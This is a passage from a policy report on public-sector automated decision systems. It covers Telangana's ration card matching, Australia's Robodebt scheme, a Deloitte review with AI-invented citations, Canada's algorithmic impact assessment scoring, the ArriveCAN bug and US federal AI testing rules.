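Bismillah Bee and at least four other women also sued in Telangana's High Court. In November 2023 the court found two of the petitioners eligible, but they had to wait until the state next issued cards. One was Maher Bee, whose family officials had rejected on the grounds that it owned a car, although her husband cannot drive because polio paralysed his left leg. Bismillah Bee was still waiting in January 2024, when the state was using the same technology to vet new applications.

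The state started issuing new ration cards again after a ten-year wait, according to Deccan Chronicle's *New ration cards being issued after 10 years in TG*, which also reports that the state ordered detailed field surveys for pending applications. South First's *‘No bribes, no brokers’* (2025) reports that the state launched more than 560,000 new cards that July. By April 2026 the state had about 10.5 million cards in total, according to the Telangana Food and Civil Supplies Department (2026). These figures do not show how many cards went to families that had wrongly lost theirs. A new card also does not repay what a family spent on food in the meantime, and the Supreme Court's order of April 2022 did not provide for compensation. There is no public sign that Posidex has paid anything.

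Officials have resumed some in-person checks. UNI (2025), an Indian news agency, reports that the minister responsible for food cards told officials to verify claims physically "wherever necessary", which leaves them to decide when a visit is needed. The Supreme Court's order covered cards the state had already cancelled. It did not require the state to test the matching software or complete an impact assessment before using the software on anyone else.

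South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026) reports that in July 2026 ASEEM and the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, called on the state to audit Samagra Vedika, stop using it until a law governs it, and restore benefits to people it wrongly excluded. They also want a published data protection impact assessment before any further merging of databases, and a human review before officials deny anyone a benefit.

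The state's chief minister, Revanth Reddy, had meanwhile ordered a single card for all welfare schemes, with AI profiling that would remove the "human interface" from welfare delivery. In one planned use, the system would automatically send death certificates to the pensions database so the state could remove the dead person's name. If the software matched a certificate to the wrong pensioner, there might be no official to notice the error before the payments stopped.

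## Australia: an unlawful debt scheme and a consultant's report with AI errors

In Telangana, officials refused to release the matching software's code because a company had rights over it. Australia's Department of Human Services did not have that excuse for Robodebt, the debt recovery scheme it began in 2015, because it had devised the scheme itself, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. The scheme ran until 2019 and was unlawful. Two years after Holmes reported, Deloitte, the consulting firm that had built Tennessee's benefits system, gave another Australian department a review of its welfare software that cited books that did not exist.

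### A year's pay in equal slices

Robodebt followed a fixed rule and used no machine learning. Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records often covered a whole year. The department used a method called income averaging, which spread the total evenly across fortnights, as Michigan's MiDAS did with quarterly wages.

Suppose a man is out of work from July to December and draws a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100 a fortnight. He truthfully reports no income. In January he finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$26,000 by the end of June. The department averages his earnings over the year's 26 fortnights and attributes A$1,000 to each, including the 13 when he earned nothing. On that income his benefit would have been A$50, so the department concludes that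 it overpaid him A$450 a fortnight and bills him A$5,850 that he does not owe.

Averaging income works reasonably well for someone with a steady wage but fails for people in casual or seasonal work, who are also more likely to need benefits for part of a year. A gap between the tax records and a person's own reports was a fair reason to ask for payslips, but the average alone could not prove a debt. The department could easily have discovered this problem by testing the method on a few hundred people whose payslips it already held.

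### The legal advice

The Department of Human Services set out the plan in a June 2014 minute that did not mention legislation as an obstacle. That October it told the Department of Social Services, which sought its own legal advice. The advice, received in November, was that income averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to the Law Society Journal, Holmes found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on to Human Services at the time.

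Later warnings did not stop the scheme either. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government continued the scheme until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal had rejected income averaging in numerous cases. Those rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the department kept averaging everyone else's income.

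The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017 but did not raise its legality. Holmes found that the resulting report gave Robodebt "a veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. In September 2017, lawyers at Social Services sought advice that would justify the averaging, according to Neilson (2023) in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. Holmes called the legal teams at both departments "compromised".

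In the preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprinted, she wrote that public servants had gone to great lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings, and that there had been "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted her verdict that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Mothers told the inquiry about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

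The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) did not report on the six people referred to it until March 2026, more than six years after the scheme stopped. Its report has a chapter on work by the consulting firm PwC, so outside advisers had some involvement. But the department had devised the rule and had the records it needed to test it, and the government had the legal advice. A vendor's secrecy makes errors harder to find, but here the government overlooked them for four years with no vendor involved.

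### What the government repaid

People with Robodebt debts began a class action in November 2019. A year later the government agreed to repay A$751 million in unlawfully collected debts, plus A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in September 2024, adding new claims based on Holmes's findings.

In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* puts the whole settlement at A$548.5 million, including up to A$60 million for administration and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs. The settlement needed the Federal Court's approval. Late registration closed on 15 May 2026, and according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, only people who had registered by then could be considered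 for a payment.

Most of the 2020 sum was the claimants' own money. Under the two settlements, claimants were to receive about A$1.34 billion in total, far more than Michigan's $20 million. Taxpayers had to pay all of it because there was no vendor to share the cost.

### Deloitte's review of another welfare system

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations runs the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which jobseekers can lose payments if they miss appointments or other obligations. In December 2024 it hired Deloitte to check whether the software behind the framework was working as intended. Deloitte had to compare the code with legislation and policy. Its final report is dated 4 July 2025.

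On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of mistakes that a welfare academic had noticed. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released the list with other documents. Deloitte had cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, and she confirmed that neither existed. It had also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that did not seem to exist. It had given a real article by Terry Carney the wrong title and, according to the academic, used it to support a point about software design that had little to do with Carney's argument. Deloitte later found errors in its summary of the court case in which Deanna Amato challenged her Robodebt debt. That case had helped to bring down the scheme.

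Deloitte explained the causes in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) has released. The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based set of tools, hosted on the department's own cloud account, to help analyse the code. But just before issuing the report, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and the firm's in-house AI tool, MyAssist, to shorten the Amato summary. They gave the same tools the list of sources and the draft citations to complete in the right style, and a language model can invent a plausible ending for an incomplete reference.

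The department's consent did not cover those jobs. Deloitte told Finance that it had informed the employment department of the "nature and cause" of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, disputed this in a reply to Deloitte, writing that its staff had apologised immediately but had never said that AI was to blame. She told the firm to correct the record and noted its admission that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI.

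The July report did not record even the AI use that the department had approved. Deloitte added a record of that use to the corrected version in September. Its covering letter does not mention adding anything similar about the citation tools.

### Do the findings stand?

After a review under its own chief risk officer, Deloitte corrected the references and its summary of the Amato case, and told the department that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. The department agreed, and a spokesman said there were "no changes to the recommendations". A critic quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) said that nobody could trust the recommendations because "the core analysis was done by an AI".

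The critic probably overstated AI's role, since Deloitte described the tools as supporting the code analysis. An invented book in a footnote also doesn't make the code analysis wrong. But Deloitte's assurances are less convincing because, as it explained in its September letter, staff had reviewed the output of both the code tools and MyAssist and missed some errors. In October Deloitte (2025) sent a formal apology in which its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Having an outside expert repeat part of the code analysis would have provided better evidence than a review by the firm that made the mistakes, but there is no public sign that anyone asked for this.

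Rishniw demanded back the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11, arguing that it was payable only for a report of professional quality. Deloitte agreed to repay it. The amount became public at a Senate hearing in October, where Finance officials called the firm's behaviour "troubling" but would not call it unethical. The Australian Greens objected in *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) that the refund was less than a quarter of the A$440,000 contract.

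The refund is a poor measure of the harm, because its size depended on how the contract had split the fee into instalments. If Deloitte's findings were sound, the department lost some staff time and credibility, and A$97,587 may have covered that loss. If Deloitte had missed a fault in the software, jobseekers could go on losing payments they were entitled to, and the refund would still have gone to the department.

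The episode would also be easy to miss in the government's records of supplier conduct. According to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), three reports to the Senate listed no breaches of the supplier code of conduct. Those reports cover only consultancies worth A$2 million or more. A proposed register of underperforming digital suppliers would mostly apply to contracts above A$4 million.

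The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* describes false citations in another Deloitte report, this one written by Deloitte Canada for Newfoundland and Labrador at a cost of C$1.6 million. The province changed its tender templates ten days after the news site exposed the false citations.

### The federal AI policy

An updated Policy for the responsible use of AI in government took effect on 15 December 2025. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025), which advises the federal government on technology, applies it to departments and most other core federal bodies, but not to defence or the intelligence agencies. The main new duty is an impact assessment. The first new requirements began on 15 June 2026, with the rest due that December, according to the Digital Transformation Agency (2026). Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to meet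 the impact assessment requirement, and until 30 April 2027 to deal with AI they were already using. In early December 2026, an agency could therefore still comply with the policy while running AI it had never assessed.

Some agencies were slow to develop an assessment process. The Department of Social Services, which had received the November 2014 legal advice, said in January 2026 that it was still developing its process and aimed to finish by 1 December. The ANU School of Cybernetics keeps a copy of the statement.

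The policy covers AI that could cause more than insignificant harm or would "materially influence administrative decisions", among other uses. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires an agency to start the assessment at the design stage, then finish it and act on the results before the system goes live. The agency first rates the risks. If they are all low, an approving officer can end the process there. Any medium or high rating leads to a fuller assessment. A high-risk system also needs oversight by a board or senior executive and a review at least once a year. Agencies should also watch for changes a vendor makes after launch.

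The agency chooses who fills in the assessment and who approves it, and the Digital Transformation Agency allows the person who fills it in to come from the team that wants the system. Robodebt is a good reason to worry about that. Its officials had legal advice available and a strong incentive to ignore it, and they could presumably have filled in an assessment without taking it seriously.

A more basic problem with the policy as an answer to Robodebt is that it might not have applied. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and dividing a number by 26, as Robodebt did, hardly counts as inference.

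New privacy legislation is broader and can cover programs that follow fixed rules. From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act require organisations, including federal agencies, to describe in their privacy policies how computer programs use personal information in significant decisions. A lawyer cited in iStart's *Know your ADM* says the duty applies to decisions made from that date, however old the system is. But a general description in a privacy policy would not have shown anyone that their own debt was wrong, and the amendments do not require agencies to test anything. Holmes had asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with business rules and algorithms open to independent experts.

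### Who must disclose, check and pay

The government published optional model contract clauses on AI before Deloitte delivered its report. Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* (2025) dates them to 17 March 2025, about three months after the department hired the firm.

*The DTA's Model AI Clauses*, a guide by the law firm Mallesons, explains the version of the clauses for suppliers who use AI in their work. The supplier must get the agency's written approval before using an AI system, check that the outputs are accurate and reliable, and keep records of what it used and how. It must also keep banned systems out of its supply chain, including its subcontractors' work. Mallesons doubts that quality checks can make an AI system reliable, and thinks a supplier should instead check that the finished product is right. The firm also warns that approving every use separately could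 slow a large project.

Other lawyers, Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025), argue in *New model clauses for AI* that the clauses favour buyers and neglect the buyer's own part in making AI work. That criticism is fair for a system that an agency configures and runs, but weaker for errors in a consultant's footnotes.

The government has since put similar terms into the standard documents for its consultancy panels, including the one through which it hired Deloitte. Under the Department of Finance's new templates, an agency states at the start whether it consents to the use of AI. If it does, bidders must explain what AI they plan to use, and the winner may use only approved systems and must check the outputs and keep detailed records. The government also planned a clause making consultants "fully responsible" for their work whether or not they used AI, according to Oberon Review's *New AI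 plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. Deloitte would have needed approval for its citation tools under these terms, but they might not have prevented the errors, because Deloitte had already trained its staff to check AI output against the sources.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* sets out in more detail who bears the losses when an agency buys an AI system as a cloud service. The seller indemnifies the agency for losses caused by the seller's breach of contract, negligence or unlawful acts, minus the share for which the agency is to blame. If the parties do not agree on a liability cap, the cap is three times the contract price.

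Suppose an agency pays A$2 million for a system and leaves the liability cap blank. The seller's negligence costs the agency A$10 million in claims and repeated work, but the agency's staff were a quarter to blame because they skipped their own checks. The seller's share is A$7.5 million, but the cap limits its payment to A$6 million, so the agency bears the other A$4 million. If the loss came from a privacy breach, the cap would not apply and the seller would owe the full A$7.5 million.

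The cap also does not apply to liability relating to "any breach of any statute". An agency might argue that this covers unlawful benefit decisions, while a seller would probably reply that it covers only the seller's own breaches. Professional firms' liability may be limited further, because the template preserves liability caps under statutory schemes. Deloitte's letters include a notice that it belongs to such a scheme, although this template is not meant for consultants' reports.

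### Checking a report and testing a system

A report doesn't change after delivery, so a buyer can check it once, before paying. One official spending five minutes on each reference could look up 150 in about two working days. Deloitte was mainly responsible for getting its citations right, but the department could have caught the invented books by searching a library catalogue.

Software in use needs repeated checks because it makes new decisions every day, and a wrong one can look just like a right one. The agency has to compare a sample of decisions with what the law requires, and do so again when the law, the data or the vendor's model changes. The cloud template has a standard clause on testing and monitoring, but acceptance tests and more detailed testing terms are optional. The agency is responsible for monitoring any refinements it makes to a ready-made product, while the seller monitors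 a bespoke one.

Deloitte's report was meant to check software already in use, so verifying its footnotes would not have been enough. To find a mistake in the code analysis, the department would have had to work out by hand, from some jobseekers' files, what the law allowed in each case and compare the answers with what the software had done.

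## Canada: testing duties that rise with a system's impact score

Australia's new policy lets an approving officer end an impact assessment once every risk is rated low. Canada's federal government instead turns the assessment answers into a score, which places a system in one of four impact levels, I to IV. Higher levels require more outside review, more training and more senior approval. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, set these rules in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019.

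### Whom the directive binds

The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own statute. The directive also excludes the armed forces and national security systems, although the government encourages departments to follow it for security systems as far as they safely can.

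Provinces and cities make their own rules. The directive would probably not cover a Canadian counterpart of Tennessee's TEDS, because the provinces run public health insurance, but it would probably cover a counterpart of Michigan's MiDAS, because unemployment insurance is federal. Ontario passed a law on public-sector AI in 2024 but has left much of the detail to regulations it has yet to publish, according to Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) in *Canada Trends and Developments*.

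Within the federal government, the directive is broader than Australia's AI policy because it covers fixed rules as well as machine learning. It applies even when an officer makes the final decision. It covers fraud scores, facial recognition that singles people out for scrutiny, and approximate matching of records if they are used in a decision about someone's rights or benefits.

The directive exempts systems that only do calculations or apply clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age. On a fair reading, it would still have covered Robodebt. The law did not prescribe dividing a year's income by 26, and the department used that calculation in place of a judgment about what someone had earned in a given fortnight. But an official could have claimed the exemption because the division is a calculation.

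Systems that a department built or bought before April 2020 are exempt too, unless the department significantly modifies them. New analytical functions or a new group of clients would count as a significant change, but security patches and routine maintenance would not. Departments can also ask a central review board for an exception to particular requirements.

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme that uses the system is responsible, unless the deputy head, the department's top civil servant, names someone else. The vendor has no duties of its own under the directive.

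No wider AI law fills that gap either. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on AI risk management in Canada, reports that a national strategy of June 2026 ruled out another general AI act in favour of narrower measures. One of them, Bill C-36, would require private organisations to explain significant automated decisions on request, but it was still before Parliament when the paper was written.

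### The latest amendments

The government has revised the directive several times. In 2023 it extended the rules to internal matters such as hiring and required departments to publish their impact assessments and peer reviews before launch, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). The latest amendments came in June 2025, and *SCITUS* gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply. The scope guide still exempted systems from before April 2020, so the deadline did not apply to every older system.

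The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) compares draft amendments with the 2023 text. The 2023 text required departments to prepare tests for bias and other unfair influences. The draft adds tests for accuracy and possible infringements of human rights. It also requires departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrule the system, and to act on what they find.

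The record of overrulings could be especially useful. If officers overrule only two of 10,000 recommendations, the software may be excellent, or the officers may be approving its recommendations without checking them. A department can find out which by having someone decide a sample of cases without seeing the recommendations. Officers are more likely to approve recommendations by habit where overruling the software takes extra work, as it did in Michigan and Telangana.

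### How the score works

The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk points add up to the raw impact score.

Questions about data carry up to 55 of the 169 risk points, and questions about the effects on people and the environment carry up to 52. The project accounts for up to 22, the system for 17, the algorithm for 15 and the type of decision for 8. The mitigation questions cover topics such as whom the department consulted, how it will check its data and how people can challenge a decision.

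The department deducts 15% from the raw impact score if the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, and otherwise deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: up to 25% is level I, 26% to 50% is level II, 51% to 75% is level III, and anything higher is level IV.

Suppose a department buys software to score applications for a disability benefit. The department gives the project 14 points, the system 10, the algorithm 9, the decision 8, the impact 29 and the data 26. The raw score is 96, or 57% of the maximum, which puts the software in level III.

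The department's mitigation answers earn 61 of 77 points, just over 79%, which is short of the 80% needed for a deduction. It then adds one more consultation and gains a point, which takes it past 80%. It can now deduct 15% of the 96-point impact score, or 14.4 points. The score falls to 81.6, or 48%, and the software moves down to level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision.

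The deduction for claimed mitigation can lower a system's level only if the raw score is near a boundary, at roughly 26% to 29%, 51% to 59%, or 76% to 88% of the maximum. The last range is wide enough for many level IV systems to drop to level III. Safeguards that a department lists in its answers can change the level, as can a new assessment. The government says that putting the required safeguards in place does not change a project's level, which is true of those adopted after the assessment.

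Public Services and Procurement Canada applied the deduction in its published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* of an AI assistant for staff who are clearing a backlog of federal pay cases. Using an older version of the questionnaire, the department reported a raw score of 54 and a mitigation score of 38. It deducted 15% from the raw score, leaving 46, and assigned the assistant to level II.

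### Weak points in the arithmetic

The instructions for unknown answers are a bigger problem than the deduction. Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it also means that unknown risks are scored as low.

If the disability software's vendor will not explain parts of its algorithm or training data, the score before any deduction might omit 12 risk points that full answers would have added. The raw score would then be 84 instead of 96, just under 50%, and the software would again fall to level II, so the vendor's secrecy would make the system look safer. A better rule would give unknown risk answers the highest score, so that the department had a reason to press the vendor for the facts before signing.

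The weights also mean that a simple program with clean data and severe consequences will score lower than many people would expect. A system that scored the maximum for impact and decision type but zero on everything else would have 60 points, or 36%, which is only level II. That combination is unlikely, since a system that can do serious harm usually handles personal data.

Departments also answer the questions about their own projects. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) notes that tools from the Government of Dubai and a university in Ghana also rely on self-assessment. The pay assistant illustrates the risk. Public Services and Procurement Canada rated its effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", although the cases concerned employees' pay. The explanation mentioned cost savings and faster resolution, but not what would happen to an employee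 if the assistant gave bad advice. The department rated the effect on health as moderate, mainly because the staff using the tool might enjoy their jobs more.

The questions are meant to measure the harm a decision could do, but the department mostly described the benefits it hoped for. These answers may not have changed the assistant's level, and staff still had to decide each case.

### What each level requires

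The table's peer review row follows the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The other rows follow the November 2024 draft, so the final wording may differ in detail. The 2023 text already required a human decision and senior approval at levels III and IV.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
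| Human involvement | System may decide alone; staff check quality and can overrule it | Same as level I | A human reviews the output and makes the final decision | Same as level III |
| Explanation | Public description of how the system works | Also individual reasons for a refusal or regulatory action | Same as level II | Same as level II |
| Training | General training for each role | Same as level I | Recurring training that includes technical aspects | Same as level III |
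| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

Level II brings in an outside expert, which is the most important step for checking the department's own work. The change that matters most to the person affected comes at level III, when a human is put back in charge of the final decision.

When mitigation claims lower a system from level II to level I, they remove the requirement for an outsider to check whether they are true. For example, a system with a raw score of 48, or 28%, is level II. A mitigation score of 62 would reduce its score to 40.8, or 24%, which is level I.

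The 2023 rules required very little at level I. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that helps organise work on benefit claims gives a raw score of 30 and places the tool at level I. The department did not need a peer review or a notice telling claimants about the system. The November 2024 draft would require a notice, some training and an official's approval at every level, but no peer review at level I.

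### Before launch

The department must complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase. Just before launch, it must complete the questionnaire again to check that it describes the system as built, and publish that second version. For a bought product, much of the design may be finished before the department sees it, so a useful first assessment has to come before the contract. The government tells departments to consult their lawyers before they develop or buy a system.

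By launch, the responsible official must also have completed any required peer review, obtained any required approval, and set up processes for testing the data and the model. For systems at level II or above, the department must have analysed how the system might affect different groups of people. The directive sets no maximum error rate and no limit on differences between groups. A department that finds its system wrongly rejects one eligible applicant in ten must therefore decide for itself whether that is acceptable. After launch, the department must monitor the results, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them.

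Peer review is meant to catch errors in the assessment as well as in the system. The reviewer first checks the department's answers and confirms the impact level. If they find a discrepancy, they should stop until the department deals with it. The Government of Canada suggests allowing one to three months and lists what the reviewer should see, including bias test results, the source code and the procurement terms.

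The reviewer examines this evidence "without necessarily replicating the outputs", so a peer review may involve no new test. Unlike the laboratory that tested NeoFace, a Canadian reviewer could meet the requirement by reading the vendor's test results and judging whether the method was sound. Such a review is useful and much cheaper than new testing, but it depends on the vendor having run the right test.

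The reviewer also has no veto. The department can reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons, and the assistant deputy minister considers the report and the department's response before launch. The department can publish a summary instead of the full report when security, privacy or intellectual property requires it. Publication puts some pressure on the assistant deputy minister, although a summary might leave out the detail that would have worried the public.

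Other vendors can serve as reviewers. A reviewer may have a conflict of interest if they helped design the system, have a professional tie to the department, or accept payment. Payment will be hard to avoid when the work takes months. The department has to assess these conflicts and reject any reviewer whose conflict it cannot resolve.

### What the vendor has to promise

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* tells officials what access to proprietary software to secure, but they need a contract to bind the vendor. The 2023 version required departments using such software to obtain and safeguard every released version, and to ensure that the government kept the right to access and test the software and to let outside experts audit it. The November 2024 draft kept these duties in slightly different words, and the current assessment guidance still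 refers to testing proprietary systems.

With such a clause, the South Wales force could have pressed NEC for more than a general assurance about training data, and officials in Telangana would have found it harder to say that Posidex's rights prevented disclosure. The clause would not have made either product's code public, because the Canadian right comes with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

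The government keeps this right only "in case it is necessary" for a specific audit, investigation, court case or similar proceeding, which does not include ordinary testing before launch. A department that copied the directive's wording into its contract might be able to examine the software after someone complained, but have no clear right to test it with its own cases before the first claimant applied.

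The contract therefore needs separate terms for acceptance tests, error rates by group and the documents a peer reviewer will ask for. It also needs to require the vendor to announce updates, because a significant change in functionality calls for a revised assessment, and the department may not know that a hosted model has changed unless the vendor tells it. If a subcontractor built the model, the main contractor must pass these terms on through flow-down clauses.

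Large vendors may refuse some of these requirements. The directive gives a department good reason to bargain for them, but no power over the vendor. A company that sells access to a model running on its own servers, for example, is unlikely to hand over every version for safekeeping. The department then has to find another supplier, seek an exception, or argue that the model is not one of the components the directive covers.

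Testing rights are also of little use to a department if it has no one who can run a test. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) advises departments not to invest in technology unless they have the capacity to understand, develop and maintain the project. Few of the agencies in the earlier cases would have met that standard.

The directive also does not specify who pays for a mistake. It requires no warranty, indemnity or minimum liability cap. If the disability software wrongly rejected 1,000 people, the department would have to correct the decisions, and its ability to recover any of its costs would depend on what it had negotiated with the vendor.

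### Assessments and the AI register

In November 2025 the federal government published its first register of AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 institutions and ranged from early projects to systems in full use. By contrast, departments had published only a few dozen algorithmic impact assessments by 2025.

The two lists count different things, so they do not show that departments had ignored the directive in nine cases out of ten. Das and colleagues found that 86% of the registered systems were for internal use. Many of these, such as tools that summarise news or search documents, make no decision about anyone and need no assessment. Others were still experiments. The register also includes institutions that the directive may not bind, and it may leave out fixed-rule systems that need an assessment but do not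 count as AI.

An "internal" system can still harm people outside government. Only an officer may use a fraud score, but a claimant can lose money because of it. The scope guide counts such a score as part of the decision. To measure compliance, someone would have to go through the register, identify the systems that influence decisions about people, and look for each one's assessment. The government could make this easy by adding the impact level and a link to the assessment to every entry. The fields that Das and colleagues describe include neither.

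The register has fields for the developer and the vendor, so the public can sometimes see who supplied a system, which is more than Dana Hall could have learned from her letter. But a company's name does not show whether the department had the right to test the product or actually tested it. Das and colleagues criticize the register more broadly for describing technical capabilities while leaving out much of the human discretion, training and uncertainty involved in using them. They call the result "visibility without contestability".

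A claimant can contest a decision only if they know that software influenced it and how. The directive's notices and individual explanations are better suited to telling them this than a register is, provided the department has recognised that the directive applies.

### If a department does not comply

The 2023 text allowed the Treasury Board to respond to a breach with any measure available under the Financial Administration Act, the statute on managing public money. It also referred to separate lists of consequences for institutions and individuals. The November 2024 draft removed that section and instead proposed that the government's chief information officer monitor compliance, recommend corrections and publish an annual summary. Before launching a system, departments would have to send the Treasury Board Secretariat a short account of how the system met the requirements.

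Earlier notice to a central office might prevent more harm than a penalty that nobody imposes. But the secretariat would rely on the department's own account, and neither version includes compensation for people harmed or penalties for vendors.

A directive also lacks the legal force of a statute. Someone who loses a benefit can challenge the decision as unfair or unreasonable under ordinary public law, and a missing assessment might help their case but would probably not be enough on its own. In *Bridges*, by contrast, the failure to investigate possible bias breached a duty in an Act of Parliament.

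### ArriveCAN

During the pandemic, travellers used the ArriveCAN app to send their health and vaccination details to the Canadian government. After an update released on 28 June 2022, the app wrongly instructed about 10,000 vaccinated travellers who used Apple devices to quarantine. The fault appears to have been an ordinary software bug, not a mistake by a machine-learning model, and the government fixed it in July.

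The Canada Border Services Agency ran the app, and the Public Health Agency of Canada was responsible for the quarantine rules. Canada's Privacy Commissioner investigated and found that the border agency had broken the Privacy Act by not taking all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it used about travellers was accurate. The app had produced the wrong instruction from correct information that the travellers had given.

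Karen Hogan, the Auditor General of Canada, reported in February 2024 that the border agency had released 177 versions of the app, often with little or no record of testing. She linked the wrongful quarantine instructions to the June 2022 release. Her office estimated that the app cost C$59.5 million but could not establish the exact figure because the agency's financial records were poor.

The Public Health Agency had published an impact assessment for the feature that recognised proof of vaccination. Its questionnaire about the feature's purpose, data and likely effects could have revealed that a wrong result might confine someone to their home for two weeks, but not a bug in code that nobody had yet written.

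The directive's rules on updates might not have caught the quarantine error either. They would have required a revised assessment if the app's functions changed, but a department could class a routine release as maintenance. A small update that breaks the quarantine instruction is as serious for the traveller as a new function that does the same.

A release test would have been a better safeguard. The agency could have kept a list of invented travellers for whom it knew the right answer, such as a vaccinated adult with an iPhone who did not need to quarantine. Before each update, it could have run the list on both Apple and Android phones and held back the release if any answer was wrong. Once someone has written such a test, a computer can repeat it for all 177 versions with little extra work. Urgency was a reason to launch the app quickly in 2020, but a weaker excuse for leaving out a repeatable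 test two years later.

The border agency used outside contractors to develop ArriveCAN, so it might in principle have tried to recover some of its losses from a company responsible for the bug. It would have had to show who wrote the faulty code, what the contract required, and who approved the release. Missing test records make all of this harder to prove. A contract that requires the vendor to deliver its test results with each version would help the agency catch errors and show who was responsible for any that got through.

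The travellers were in an even weaker position, because the Privacy Commissioner can find that an agency broke the Privacy Act and recommend changes, but cannot order it to pay damages. A traveller who had lost two weeks' wages would have had to bring a separate claim against the government to recover them.

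## United States: federal testing rules and the 2026 contract clause

US federal policy divides AI into two categories, compared with four levels in Canada's directive. Agencies must test high-impact AI and assess its likely effects before they use it, but they don't have to do either for other AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), better known as memorandum M-25-21, sets out this rule. Vought issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers how agencies should buy AI.

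In October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, began requiring a clause on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The clause gives agencies some of the access they need to gather the information about a system that the memoranda call for.

### Which uses count

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or safety. This applies even if a human makes the final decision. The memo also lists uses it presumes to be high-impact, including deciding who gets or keeps federal benefits, detecting fraud against government services, identifying criminal suspects and recognising faces in public places.

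An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing why a particular use does not meet the definition. The argument will often be about the words "principal basis". Suppose a federal agency bought the fraud score that stopped Dana Hall's rent money. If a score above 80 suspends a payment, the score is plainly a principal basis for the suspension. If a caseworker only uses the score to choose which files to open first, the agency could argue that the caseworker's own reading is the basis, although a bad score would still determine who gets investigated.

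The official must notify the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the determination. That officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, and so has a reason to keep the rules' scope narrow.

A larger gap comes from the definition of AI, which excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. Michigan's MiDAS, Tennessee's TEDS and Australia's Robodebt all worked that way, so M-25-21 would not have required testing even if a US federal agency had run them. The memorandum also does not bind state agencies such as TennCare. It does not cover national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from the rules on high-impact AI.

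### Testing without the code

A federal agency must test an AI system even if the vendor does not let it see the source code, the model or the data. In that case, the agency must use another method, such as querying the service and observing the outputs, or giving the vendor test cases and getting the results back.

For example, an agency might have 2,000 benefit claims that investigators have already resolved, 200 of them fraudulent. It sends the files to the vendor without the outcomes. The model flags 300 claims, of which 150 are fraudulent. The agency learns, without seeing any code, that half the flags are wrong and that the model misses a quarter of the fraudulent claims. South Wales Police could have asked NEC for a test like this.

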